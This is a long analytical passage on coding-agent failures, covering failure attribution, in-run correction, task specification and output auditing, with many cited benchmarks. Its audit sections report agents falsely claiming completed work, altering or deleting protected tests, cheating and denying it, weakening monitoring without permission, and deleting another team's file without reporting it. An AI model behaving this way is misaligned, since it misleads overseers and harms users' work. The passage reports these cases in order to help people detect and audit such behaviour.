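People who share detailed definitions agree well on how to apply them. Barke and colleagues had three annotators label the same 30 runs and found an average Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. In *Failure as a Process*, kappa was 0.83 for the causes and at least 0.94 for the timing. The two AI reviewers in the six-harness study reached only 0.60.

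The agreement in *Failure as a Process* may be somewhat inflated, because both annotators worked from labels that a Claude model had drafted. People can also agree closely within one study while another study labels the same run differently. Barke and colleagues reused runs from an earlier collection, Who&When. In one run, the Who&When annotators had marked an error, but the agent later recovered from it by switching tools. Barke and colleagues therefore chose a later step, where the agent invented a file path.

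A high score for matching human labels doesn't necessarily show skill at diagnosis. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports results for a small model's runs on *τ*-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks. Always naming the last step matched the label 88% of the time for airline tasks and 96% for shop tasks. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined runs with planted errors. In one set, no written reasoning followed the error, so picking the last step with reasoning found it 99.7% of the time.

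Reruns reveal such shortcuts. When Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to change the last step, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points. GPT-6 Astra agreed most often with the other models about which step was decisive, but ranked eighth at repairing the runs.

Lists of failure types transfer between settings better than the frequencies of those types do. Barke and colleagues applied their nine types to new collections without adding any, but missing information from the user caused a third of the customer-service failures and none of those on web and file tasks. In *Failure as a Process*, neglect or misuse of available information caused the largest share of failures for all 21 combinations of model and harness, but that share ranged from 44% to 80%. A team can therefore use a published list of types, but it needs to count its own failures before deciding what to fix.

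### Comparing failed runs with successful ones

Researchers can also look for behaviour that is more common in failed runs, but the result can depend on which runs they compare. For each of the 19 agents that Mehtiyev and Assunção studied, failed runs were longer on average than successful ones, by between 14% and 112%. But when they compared different agents on the same task, successful runs were longer on average, at 44.0 steps compared with 39.6 for failed runs. Successful runs were longer on 263 of the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not.

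The reversal happens because hard tasks produce both longer runs and more failures. Suppose that successful runs take 22 steps and failed runs take 20 on an easy task, while successful runs take 62 and failed runs take 60 on a hard one. If an agent succeeds in nine of ten runs on the easy task and one of ten on the hard task, its successful runs average 26 steps and its failed runs average 56. Across both tasks, the failed runs are more than twice as long on average, even though they are slightly shorter on each task.

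Neither comparison shows whether a particular agent should take more steps. On the same task, the successful runs may be longer only because stronger agents tend to work more thoroughly. Separating the effect of run length from that of agent strength would require many runs of each agent on each task, and Mehtiyev and Assunção had only one run of each.

The same problem affects their finding that agents which read more code before their first edit solved more tasks. The correlation across the 19 agents was 0.68, but the group ranged from Claude 3 Opus, which began editing immediately, to Claude Opus 4.5, so telling the older model to read first might not help it much. Sensible habits also aren't always necessary. An agent built on the model Doubao solved 78% of the tasks while spending almost none of its steps on testing.

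In *What Resolve Rate Hides*, Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) used fixed rules instead of a model's judgment to search for more specific warning signs in 2,500 runs by five agents on SWE-bench Verified. One sign was a "search loop", defined as at least ten searches or file reads in a row without an edit or a test. Search loops appeared in 56% of failed runs and 41% of successful ones. They also appeared in 34% of runs on easy tasks and 68% on hard ones, so they may mostly reflect how hard the task is.

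Search loops were also more common in failed runs on SWE-Bench Pro, so they were a consistent sign of failure. Several other signs were inconsistent. Repeating the same search was linked to failure on SWE-bench Verified but to success on SWE-Bench Pro, and so was switching back and forth between reading a file and making edits that didn't last. A team that stopped runs because of such signs could stop some that would have succeeded.

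Shu and colleagues got more useful information by comparing a failed run with a successful run on the same task. Differences in which files the agents opened were sometimes uninformative. When GPT-5.4 ran in both Codex and OpenCode, the choice of files differed in 95% of the pairs where one run failed and the other succeeded, but also in 93% of all pairs. Checking which function the agent worked on was more informative, because it separates an agent that never found the right code from one that found it and wrote a bad fix. When the failed run worked on a different function, the difference typically appeared about 20 steps before the run ended. The researchers present these comparisons as a way to decide where to look, and say the comparisons can't establish why a particular run failed.

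Any comparison between two agents also shows differences in working style that are unrelated to success. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, examined 143,209 runs. They compared 60 pairs of agents that used the same harness with different models and had resolve rates within one percentage point of each other. In 58 of the pairs, the agents differed on at least three of six measures, which included the number of actions and how often they ran tests.

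Badertdinov and Golubev split each agent's repeated runs into two groups and compared them to see how many differences in behaviour could be due to chance. At least one measure differed in 31% of these comparisons, but at least three differed in fewer than 1%. A developer who finds a single difference in behaviour after changing a prompt may therefore be seeing only random variation.

One reason longer runs can be better is that the agent checks its finished work more often. In the same study, when Badertdinov and Golubev raised the reasoning effort of Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code from the lowest to the highest setting they tested, the average run grew from 31 actions to 54. The share of runs in which the agent inspected its work after the last edit rose from 13% to 67%, while unproductive actions at the end of a run did not increase.

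### Correcting an agent while it works

If common errors leave recognisable traces, software might correct them before the run fails. Meta tried this with a system called Wink (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, *Wink*, 2026). The researchers studied hundreds of runs that Meta's developers had disliked and found three broad kinds of misbehaviour: departing from the user's request, repeating steps without making progress, and repeatedly misusing tools. An automatic classifier then found at least one of these in about 29% of nearly 43,000 ordinary runs.

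Newer models didn't reduce every kind of failure. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to follow instructions in 13% of runs, compared with 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it got stuck in loops more often (3.6% of runs, compared with 2.2%).

Wink reads the trajectory every few steps while the agent continues to work. When it detects misbehaviour, it adds a correction to the conversation, such as an instruction to stop rereading a file that hasn't changed. The agent recovered in 91% of runs that received one correction and 79% of runs that received several. When it failed to recover, it was most often because it ignored the correction.

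An agent counted as "recovered" if a language model read the next 15 steps and judged that the misbehaviour had stopped and the agent was making progress, whether or not it finished the task. The 91% includes agents that would have recovered anyway. Nanda and colleagues noticed that when a correction arrived late, the agent had sometimes already solved the problem by itself.

Their controlled tests show much smaller effects. In one, the detector found misbehaviour in 18.6% of its checks when Wink only watched and in 15.1% when it also sent corrections, a drop of about a fifth. In a 15-day trial, Meta switched Wink on for half of its traffic. Failed tool calls fell by 4.2%, tokens per session by 5.3%, and interventions by engineers by 4.2%. These averages include many sessions in which nothing went wrong, so the benefit was probably larger in the others. If the whole drop in interventions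 came from the 29% of runs with misbehaviour, and engineers stepped in equally often in all runs, interventions in those runs would have fallen by about 14%. Wink saves some work, but far less than a 91% recovery rate suggests, and Nanda and colleagues tested it only at Meta.

Spotting an error during a run can be harder than finding it afterwards. Canale and Soulis also had five models watch runs in progress, without knowing how they would end, and let each model change one action. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate of the failing runs by 30.6 points, compared with 45.2 points when it could read the complete run and knew that it had failed. During live runs, it often stepped in too early and told the agent to read something, so the agent could still make its original mistake later. The other three models that took both tests showed no significant difference between the two.

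Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening parts of 600 coding runs and asked whether each run was already beyond recovery. Its "yes" answers were right 82% of the time, but it missed most of the unrecoverable runs. It caught 18% of them when given only the task's name, and 29% when also given the main requirements. A run that neglects a requirement can look orderly to a reader who doesn't know what the user asked for, and the requirements made the largest proportional difference on these runs, raising the share caught from 3% to 22%.

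## Precise task specification: what it fixes and what it does not

An agent that doesn't know all the requirements can do careful work on the wrong thing. A task specification states what the result must do, what the agent must not change, and how someone will judge the result.

If agents fail because people tell them too little, supplying the missing information should make them succeed more often. Researchers have tested this in several experiments. In one, the added information turned most of the failures into successes. In another, which used much larger assignments, agents completed no more assignments with the added information than without it.

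### One vague request, rewritten

In the invented shop from the previous section, customers with a discount code pay the right price, but their confirmation e-mail shows the full price. The shop's owner might ask an agent: "The confirmation e-mail ignores discount codes. Please fix it." A precise version of the request has five parts:

| Part | Line in the request | Failure it rules out |
|---|---|---|
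| Required behaviour | The total in the e-mail must equal the amount the customer paid. | The agent adds a note about the discount but leaves the wrong total. |
| Examples | With a 10% code, a 100.00 order shows 90.00 and a 19.99 order shows 17.99. Without a code, 100.00 shows 100.00. | The agent rounds wrongly, or applies a discount to every order. |
| What must stay unchanged | Don't change the amount charged, the existing tests or anything in `old_shop/`. | The agent charges the full price so that the two totals match, deletes a failing test or edits the leftover pricing file. |
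| Interface | Other programs call `send_confirmation(order)`, so keep its name and input. | The e-mail is right, but the program that sends invoices crashes. |
| How the result will be judged | The three examples and the full test suite must pass. Report any failure with its output. | The agent dismisses a failing e-mail test as unrelated and declares the job done. |

The third line would have ruled out the mistake in the 14-step run, where the agent edited the old pricing file. None of the lines specifies how to make the repair, so the agent can still use any method that meets them.

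Benchmark makers write similar documents. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents build or improve other agents, the files for building a new agent list a goal, an interface contract, constraints and the available resources. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) describes a way to check that a specification is usable, in which one author writes tests from it and another independently writes a program from it. At each stage of a project, the new tests must fail on the previous version of that program and pass on the new one. If the two authors interpret a line differently, the program is likely to fail a test, and someone can correct the wording before any agent sees it.

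### Shortened bug reports

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran an early experiment of this kind on SWE-bench Verified. They had GPT-4o shorten the bug reports, mostly by cutting code snippets and error messages. Agents then worked from the full report, the short one, or the short one with the chance to question a simulated user who had the full report.

All six models resolved more tasks when they could ask questions, with relative gains of up to 74%, and they resolved even more when given the full report. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-report resolve rate by asking questions, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

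These gains depended on a prompt that required the models to ask questions. Without it, they rarely asked any, and only two could reliably tell a shortened report from a complete one. The experiment may also mismeasure the value of the missing details, because the simulated user could reveal which files needed editing and Qwen 3 Coder sometimes filled gaps in the short reports from prior knowledge of the code.

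### Incomplete requests from paying clients

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) made the same comparison with much larger jobs. Its 100 tasks are based on software projects from the freelance marketplace Upwork, where some of the researchers work. Each project had paid at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request and can ask a simulated client any number of questions, but only before it starts to code. It passes a task only if its software passes every acceptance test.

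GPT-6 Astra did best of nine models, with 67% of the tasks. The researchers ran two weaker models under three conditions:

| Model | No questions | Questions to the client | Complete requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Complete requirements cut GPT-5.6 Luna's failures from 94 to 25, which is strong evidence that missing information causes failures. Asking questions closed 62% of the gap between no questions and complete requirements for GPT-5.6 Luna, and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash.

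The scores of agents that couldn't ask questions may exaggerate the harm done by a vague request. The acceptance tests run every program in a fixed way, with fixed input and output formats, and the agent had to learn some of these details from the client. An agent that couldn't ask may have built working software that the tests couldn't start, much as the pylint fix failed because of a function name. This is less of a problem when comparing agents that could ask questions with agents given complete requirements, because the researchers told agents to ask about such details.

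Li and colleagues also tested whether the agents had understood the answers. In a separate run, each agent answered 512 questions about the requirements, roughly five per task. Depending on the model, the agent's software met a requirement 86% to 91% of the time when the agent answered the question about it correctly, and 34% to 68% of the time when it answered incorrectly. A developer could check an agent's understanding with little effort by asking it to explain the important requirements before it writes any code.

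In 6% to 8% of all cases, the agent explained the requirement correctly but wrote software that failed the test. If such failures occurred independently at a rate of 7%, they would cause about 30% of tasks with five requirements to fail (1 − 0.93⁵). That is close to the 25% and 29% of tasks that the two models still failed when given complete requirements.

### Users who are vague or change their minds

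Simulated clients who know exactly what they want are easier to work with than many real users. In *SWE-DIVE*, Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu (2026) simulated three other kinds of user: one who gives vague instructions, one who changes direction halfway, and one who makes precise corrections. The agent was OpenCode running Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025.

In one task, a function in the astronomy library astropy gave wrong results for certain nested models. Given the original bug report, the agent fixed the bug by changing one line. With the vague user, it also began by changing that line. The user then asked whether the fix handled every combination and told the agent to make sure it did. The agent rewrote much of the file and broke 10 of the 13 existing tests. An instruction to keep existing tests passing might not have prevented this, because the agent reported that it couldn't run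 the full test suite on its machine.

This was one of only 11 tasks. The agent resolved four with the user who made corrections, four with the one who changed direction, three with the vague one and three from the original report. It broke existing tests in five tasks with the user who made corrections, four with the one who changed direction, five with the vague one and two from the original report. If the type of user made no difference, a gap as large as five against two would still arise by chance about 18% of the time.

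The experiment also provides little evidence about requirements that change. The original tests still graded the result, so a user could switch to a different method but not change the final behaviour. The simulated users had also seen the correct solution and could steer the agent towards it.

### SWE-CoWork's simulated company

Xuan's benchmark, SWE-CoWork, comes closer to how employees find out what to build. Each of its 101 assignments uses a different open-source project, and together they cover 11 programming languages. Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*, reports that the agent starts with a note of about 200 words and has eight hours to finish. The reference solutions add an average of nearly 3,000 lines of code across 60 files, so the assignments are far larger than a typical SWE-bench task.

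The agent works with 26 simulated colleagues, all played by GPT-5.6 Terra. On average, six of them know requirements that the agent needs. *На экзаменах гении, в офисе беспомощны. ИИ-программисты провалили более 90% рабочих задач* (Antipov, 2026) reports that some documents describe plans the company has dropped, and others contradict the developers' chat messages. A colleague may know only part of the answer, refer the agent to someone else or ask it to wait.

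To complete an assignment, the agent must meet every requirement without breaking anything that already worked. The researchers also gave two of the eleven models all the requirements at the start:

| Model | Fail-to-pass tests passed | Assignments completed | Tests passed with all requirements given | Assignments completed with all requirements given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 | about 79% | 8 of 101 |
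| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 | not tested | not tested |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 | about 55% | 1 of 101 |

None of the other eight models completed more than one assignment. DeepSeek V4 Pro typically sent its colleagues no messages and obtained about 2% of the requirements they held.

#### Where Claude Opus 5.5 lost track

In Opus 5.5's runs, on average 93% of its first questions about a piece of work went to the colleague responsible for it, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. One reason was that when a colleague asked it to wait, it often never asked again (153 of 450 cases), although Antipov notes that it still had hours left.

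Many failures occurred even though the agent had the relevant information. Of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a particular requirement, 56% involved a requirement that Opus 5.5 already had. In 49 runs, it stopped with part of the assignment unfinished. Its final reports listed 826 requirements as done, but 255 of those failed their tests.

Clear instructions about what to leave alone didn't always work either. The instructions for 94 assignments explicitly prohibited changes to existing tests, but the agent changed or deleted test code in 15 of them. The lines in the shop's request therefore rule out a failure only if the agent follows them or someone checks. For example, the owner could restore the original test files before running the tests.

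#### What the unchanged completion count means

GPT-6 Astra's test pass rate rose by 16 percentage points when it had every requirement, so the missing information did matter. But it completed only eight of the 101 assignments with or without the full requirements, so incomplete information can't be the only reason it failed the other 93.

Precise specifications may still help with such work even when they don't raise the number of completed assignments. Suppose an assignment has 20 requirements, and the agent meets 13 when it has to gather them and 16 when it receives them all. The assignment is incomplete both times, but a developer who takes over has four requirements left to meet instead of seven. An assignment can also fail because of both missing information and faulty code, and supplying the information won't complete it while the code is still faulty. If models become better at implementing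 long lists of requirements, supplying the full list could start to raise the number of completed assignments.

The counts are also small. If complete requirements had raised GPT-6 Astra's chance of completing an assignment from 8% to 12%, there would still have been about a 13% chance that it completed eight or fewer. But a rise as large as the ones in Li and colleagues' experiment would have been obvious.

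The two studies differ most in how much the agent had to get right. Li and colleagues' tasks have about five requirements each, and agents given complete information could usually meet all of them. In SWE-CoWork, an agent given complete information still failed a fifth of the tests, which covered changes to dozens of files. An agent that has to ask for requirements can't normally do better than one that receives them all. This limits the success rate that better questions can achieve to roughly 75% for GPT-5.6 Luna on the Upwork tasks and 8% for GPT-6 Astra in SWE-CoWork.

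It is uncertain how far these figures apply to real companies. Cornelißen points out that the study didn't test whether human colleagues would answer as GPT-5.6 Terra did, and that another model classified the agents' behaviour. Low completion rates also aren't typical of every simulated workplace. In *ORGWorld*, Wong (2026) tested agents on 56 nine-hour workdays, each with 15 simulated colleagues and a project that needed their help. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of these days without missing a duty or doing anything prohibited, though 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. This suggests that the best agents can keep track of many duties and colleagues, but the work was general office administration, so the result doesn't show whether they could also write 3,000 lines of correct code on the same day.

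### When an existing program is the specification

Agents have done far better on some large jobs with nearly complete specifications. In *Zero2Repo* (Ai and Yang, 2026), agents rebuilt 17 open-source projects from an empty folder, using a requirements document and an interface contract derived from the originals. The best of 18 combinations of model and harness passed every hidden test for 15 of the 17. The models may have seen the original projects in training, and an agent that starts from nothing has no existing features to break. Still, the result shows that agents can turn a long written specification into a complete program, at least when the program resembles one that already exists.

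A working program that the agent can run is an even fuller specification. Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, and Claude Code is built on it. In May 2026, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to port it from the programming language Zig to Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Bun, 2026), Sumner discloses that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him, and that much of the port used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

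A long series of memory errors prompted the port. In one, a program crashed if it reset a compressed data stream while Bun was still writing to it. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes before the program can run.

*Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026) describes how Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig were ported to Rust in 11 days. Up to 64 copies of Claude ran at once. One agent wrote code, two others looked for errors, and another corrected them. The model calls would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimated that three developers would have needed about a year to do the same work by hand.

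This job had few of the gaps that troubled agents in SWE-CoWork. If it was unclear what a feature should do, the answer was in the old code, so nobody had to ask a colleague. The agents also had a test suite that didn't depend on the programming language. The port passed the whole suite on six platforms, with no tests removed or skipped, before the team merged it on 14 May.

#### What the tests missed

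Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, objected to the port on 9 July, the day after Sumner's account appeared. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) argues that the main problem with Bun was the quality of its code. 机器之心's *仅11天，Claude重写百万行代码，AI史诗级工程却引来愤怒* (2026) reports that Kelley also asked why Bun's tests hadn't caught the bugs in the Zig version if they were good enough to show that a million lines of unreviewed Rust were safe.

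A test suite can check ordinary behaviour thoroughly and still miss a crash that happens only when two events coincide. The port passed every test, but the team later found 19 things that had worked in the old version and no longer did. The team says it has fixed them all, but there may be others that nobody has noticed yet.

The team also had checks beyond the old tests. Rust's compiler checks code for memory errors whether or not the tests cover it, except in sections marked "unsafe", which make up about 4% of the new code, or 27,000 lines. After the port, the team did 11 rounds of security review and began continuously feeding random input to Bun's parsers. The team reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig release.

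Finishing the job also took much longer than 11 days. By late July, Claude Code was running on the port, but other users could get the port only as a preview. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, found on 27 July that Bun had published no new stable release for 11 weeks, its longest gap since at least 2022. The number of open pull requests from the project's bot had nearly doubled in 18 days, to 2,475. Someone still has to accept or reject each of these requests, but many could be small improvements, so their number doesn't show how well the port works.

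The Bun port shows that agents can produce a very large working program when its behaviour is already defined and they can test their work as they go. It is much weaker evidence about assignments like SWE-CoWork's, where the agent must add features that no existing program has. The port also does not separate the effect of the specification from the effects of the model, the budget and the expert supervisor, who had written the first version of Bun.

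### Does a complete specification cost as much as the code?

One objection to precise specifications is that writing one that settles every detail of a program's behaviour may take as long as writing the program. Benchmark makers' methods support this. To check their specifications, Li and colleagues and *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* both needed a complete working solution for every task. A benchmark can reuse each solution to test many agents, but a developer with a single task would have already finished it by writing the solution.

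Most requests, however, don't need to settle every detail. The shop's owner doesn't care how the agent calculates the discount, and three examples are much shorter than the code that satisfies them. An extra line is worth writing if it saves more work than it takes to write. By the break-even rule from earlier, if review catches every failure, an extra half hour of specification for a four-hour task is worthwhile when it raises the success rate by more than 12.5 percentage points (0.5/4). When a fifth of the failures slipped through, the average failure wasted 7.2 hours, so a gain of about 7 points was enough. Precision is therefore worth more when mistakes waste more time or are harder to notice.

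In Li and colleagues' results, GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate was 26 percentage points higher with complete requirements than with answers to its own questions. By the same rule, if a failed job means starting again by hand, it would be worth spending up to 26% of the manual working time on writing those requirements. In SWE-CoWork, full requirements produced no extra completed assignments, so writing them would save time overall only if it reduced repair work by more than the time it took.

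Reuse can reduce the time spent on specification per task much further. If the shop's owner spends two hours on tests for the e-mail code and uses them for 20 later tasks, that is six minutes per task. A gain of 2.5 points per four-hour task then makes up for those six minutes. Sumner's $165,000 doesn't include the cost of the specification, because the old version of Bun, which Sumner had started writing in 2021, and its tests already existed. A team with a good test suite can use it in the same way for ports, speed improvements and upgrades, where the behaviour should stay the same.

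Reuse helps less with new features, because the old tests show only what the agent must not break. Some requirements also don't exist yet when the work begins. Li and colleagues examined when clients in the original Upwork conversations stated requirements missing from their first request. On average, 69% of these appeared in the first quarter of the conversation, so early questions can uncover many of them. Even a careful specification written after that first quarter would have missed the other 31%.

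## Auditing what the agent delivers

Even when a request is precise, someone has to check whether the agent met it. An output audit checks the delivered work, and the agent's claims about it, by means the agent doesn't control. Reading the agent's closing report is quicker, but the model that did the work also wrote the report. By the break-even rule, an agent must succeed more often to be worth using when more of its failures go undetected, so a better audit can make the same agent worthwhile.

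### Why the agent's own report is weak evidence

In October 2026, *AgentSWE* compared 61 final reports by coding agents with the agents' trajectories, the files they delivered and the feedback they had received. These records contradicted nine of the 40 reports that declared the work complete and none of the 21 that admitted failure or partial completion, so an agent's admission that work is unfinished is more reliable than its claim that work is complete.

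Nine is a minimum, because *AgentSWE* counted a report as false only if the agent's own records contradicted it. In SWE-CoWork, where hidden tests checked each claim, Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong about nearly a third of the requirements it listed as done.

Severe false claims seem to be rarer in everyday use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the evaluation group Transluce, used AI judges to look for overselling, meaning overconfident, misleading or false statements about success. The judges found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of real coding sessions, and in 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own work.

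An agent can also report its test results truthfully and still be wrong, because its tests may contain the same misunderstanding as its code. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Ten agents had to build 73 features in successive stages, 263 stages in total, with each stage extending the agent's own earlier code. Hidden tests graded every stage, but the agents never saw the results.

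In 74% of the stages, the agent's last test run passed. Of those stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 45.2% of the stages in which the last run failed. The agent's own test results were therefore a weak indicator of whether its work was right.

Unfair hidden tests could produce the same pattern. To check for this, the study's first author examined 60 stages where the agent's own tests covered every stated criterion and passed, but the hidden tests failed. In 34 stages, a specification explicitly stated the behaviour that the first failing test required. In 12 others, that behaviour followed from the specifications, and in the remaining 14 it followed from the existing code. Only one person made these judgments, but they suggest that the agents could usually have known what the tests would require.

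Asking the agent may not help either. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five models, that all five cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

### Three faults to look for

A bad delivery may involve an unsupported claim, a result fitted to the visible examples, or cheating. The invented shop, whose confirmation e-mail ignores discount codes, shows how these three problems differ.

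If the agent runs only the e-mail test and then reports that the full test suite passes, that claim is unsupported, even if the code turns out to be right.

Now suppose the agent's code takes 10% off whenever an order has a discount code. Both discount examples in the owner's request used a 10% code, so they come out right, but a customer with a 20% code still sees the wrong total. The code fits the examples without meeting the requirement. The agent may have broken no rule, and its report of success may be honest.

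If the agent instead makes the test accept the full price, it has cheated.

Whether fitting counts as cheating depends on the task's rules. Some of *AgentSWE*'s tasks forbid agents to build the visible examples into their code, so an agent that does this on those tasks has also cheated. One delivery can have all three faults, but distinguishing them is useful because each needs a different check. Auditors can find an unsupported claim by reading the trajectory, a fitted result by trying a new example, and many kinds of cheating by running protected tests.

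### Rerun the checks in a clean copy

The auditor takes the codebase as it was before the agent started, applies only the delivered change, restores the original test files and runs the full test suite on a machine the agent hasn't used. This exposes false claims about those tests, altered tests, and programs that work only because of something left on the agent's machine.

It also ensures that the auditor tests the version the agent delivered. In one *AgentSWE* run, GPT-5.5 reported that it had improved how a program read its input and saved its output. Those changes were in a later version that scored worse and was not delivered. The delivered file was identical to the one GPT-5.5 had started with.

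If a test fails, the auditor should also run it on the original code. Agents rarely do this. In Wang and colleagues' study, the agent's last test run failed in 367 stages, and in 321 of these the agent dismissed the failure as unrelated to its work or already there before it started. It had first run the same test on the code from the start of the stage in only 23 of those 321 stages.

Some of the dismissals were probably correct, since 45.2% of the 367 stages passed the hidden tests. If the 321 stages with dismissals failed at the same rate as all 367, about 176 of them failed. But a stage can fail for reasons unrelated to the test the agent dismissed, so 176 is not a count of real failures wrongly dismissed.

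A failure that predates the agent's work may still be related to it. In the shop, the e-mail test failed before the agent began because it checks for the bug the owner reported. On a long job, a failure that predates the agent's latest change may also come from one of its earlier changes. In 94.9% of cases where a stage failed, the agents in Wang and colleagues' study never noticed their earlier error. The auditor should therefore compare the result with the code from before the agent's first change as well as from before its latest one.

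A clean rerun can't reveal a fault that the tests don't cover. If an agent wrote a program that took 10% off for every discount code, it would pass tests that used only 10% codes.

### Run tests the agent never saw

The auditor can catch a fitted result only with examples the agent hasn't seen. The shop's owner could withhold an order with a 20% code, one with a fixed 5.00 discount and one with an expired code.

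*AgentSWE* shows how much difference such examples can make. Its coding agents built other agents for jobs such as translating scientific papers or answering questions from a database. For each new agent, the builder received written requirements and two visible examples. It could submit its work up to ten times and get feedback on those examples each time. The finished agent then ran on six unseen cases, and a model graded its results from 0 to 100.

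Five models each built ten new agents, for 50 runs. In 11 runs, the last score on the visible examples was at least 90. The agents from those runs averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases, slightly below the average of 11.2 for all 50, so a high visible score was no sign of a better result.

The clearest case was a database agent built by Qwen3.6, a small model. The agent matched phrases from the two visible requests and ran queries written just for those requests. Its visible score reached 96, but it failed all six unseen cases.

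Fitting explains only part of the drop from 90 to 9.9. The unseen cases were designed to cover requirements that the builder had received in writing but not seen in an example. Many delivered agents also stopped working on new input. In 157 of the 270 unseen runs with a recorded trajectory, the agent crashed, ran out of time or produced nothing the grader could use.

Another group of *AgentSWE* tasks avoids the problem of untested requirements. In these tasks, builders improved an existing agent, and the visible and unseen cases came from the same pool. The chosen versions gained an average of 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the unseen ones. Some of this gap would arise even if builders hadn't tailored their agents to the visible cases, because choosing the version with the best visible score favours one that was lucky on those cases. But builders did tailor their agents to them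 in 14 of the 25 runs.

Withholding some examples from the agent may not hurt its performance much. On two tasks, *AgentSWE* varied the number of visible examples and built each agent three times. Showing two examples instead of none raised the unseen score by about 30 points. Showing four instead of two left one task's score about the same and lowered the other's from 33.5 to 15.2. With only three builds each, the drop could be chance. Still, someone with four good examples could reasonably show the agent two and hold back the other two.

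Unseen tests should cover the whole product as well as its newest part. In Wang and colleagues' study, the last stage passed its own tests in 273 runs, but 69 of those runs failed when the researchers tested the complete feature.

The tests themselves can be wrong, as the audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro showed, so an unexpected failure is a reason to reread the requirement before blaming the agent. Tests also become less useful once the agent knows about them. After the owner tells the agent that the 20% order failed, the next audit needs a different order.

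### Compare each claim with the trajectory

The auditor looks for the action that supports each important claim in the agent's report. If the agent reports that all tests pass, the trajectory should contain a full test run after the last edit. Four of the six false reports about newly built agents in *AgentSWE* would fail this check, because in them the agent vouched for code whose final version had never run. The auditor needs the trajectory that the harness recorded, because a summary by the agent could be wrong in the same way as its report.

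This step can't show that a well-supported claim is true, because an agent may have run every test it mentions and still have tested for the wrong result.

The trajectory can also show how an agent passed the tests. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,136 passing runs on 47 SWE-bench Verified tasks. It compared each run with other successful runs on the same task, and gave higher scores to runs that took similar steps and moved in an orderly way from reading code to editing it and then testing it. It labeled runs below a fixed score "Lucky Passes".

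There were 122 such runs, or 10.7% of the total. The share ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Newer models didn't always do better, since Claude Opus 4.6 had a share of 18.7%. Sahoo and colleagues sorted the 122 into five groups:

| What happened | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent kept trying until something worked | 42 |
| The fix was partial, but the tests had gaps | 41 |
| The run was short and the agent never checked its work | 19 |
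| The approach was unusual but valid | 15 |
| The agent explored at great length without focus | 5 |

Brittle trial and error in the strict sense therefore accounts for 42 runs, or 3.7% of the passes. The delivered code may still be correct, and 15 of the agents had found another good method. The label matters more for the next task, because an agent that stumbled on a fix may not find it again, and repeated guessing is dangerous where actions are hard to undo. Running the agent again on the same task would show how much its success depended on luck.

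An orderly trajectory doesn't prove that the result is right. When Sahoo and colleagues used a closely related score to tell passing runs from failing ones, it was correct 72% of the time, compared with about 63% for calling every run a pass.

### Read the change for edits outside the task

Next, the auditor reads every change the agent made and asks why the task needed it. In the shop, an edit to the amount charged, an edit to a test file, or a list of the owner's example orders inside the discount code would stand out.

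Edits that weaken later checks deserve special attention because they could hide future failures, even if they don't affect the current result. Transluce's judges found severe cases of agents weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions.

Reading a change doesn't show whether it works. *AgentSWE* had GPT-5.6 Sol grade the source code of all 50 newly built agents without running them. The reviewer could hardly tell complete failures from partial successes: agents that scored zero on the unseen cases averaged 44.2 points for their code, and the others averaged 45.8. These averages exclude Qwen3.6's deliveries, which were poor by both measures. In another group of tasks, an agent for writing documentation ran without errors and declared its work complete, yet four of its five required types of output were empty in every unseen case.

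The code change also doesn't show what the agent did outside the codebase. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test by the security company Gray Swan in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. An auditor would have to look for the deletion in the trajectory or the storage system's records.

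### Choose what to audit by risk

Few teams have time to do all this for every delivery. Suppose agents deliver 100 changes a week, and each takes half an hour to audit. Ten affect payments, where an undetected fault creates 20 hours of extra work, and 90 affect the wording of web pages, where it creates half an hour. One in ten changes of each kind is faulty. Without audits, faults create an average of 20 hours of extra work a week for payments (10 × 0.1 × 20) and 4.5 hours for web pages (90 × 0.1 × 0.5).

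Auditing 20 changes at random takes ten hours and, even if it catches every fault in them, prevents only a fifth of the damage, or 4.9 hours. Auditing only the ten payment changes takes five hours and prevents 20 hours of damage. Whether an audit saves more time than it takes therefore depends on which changes the team selects.

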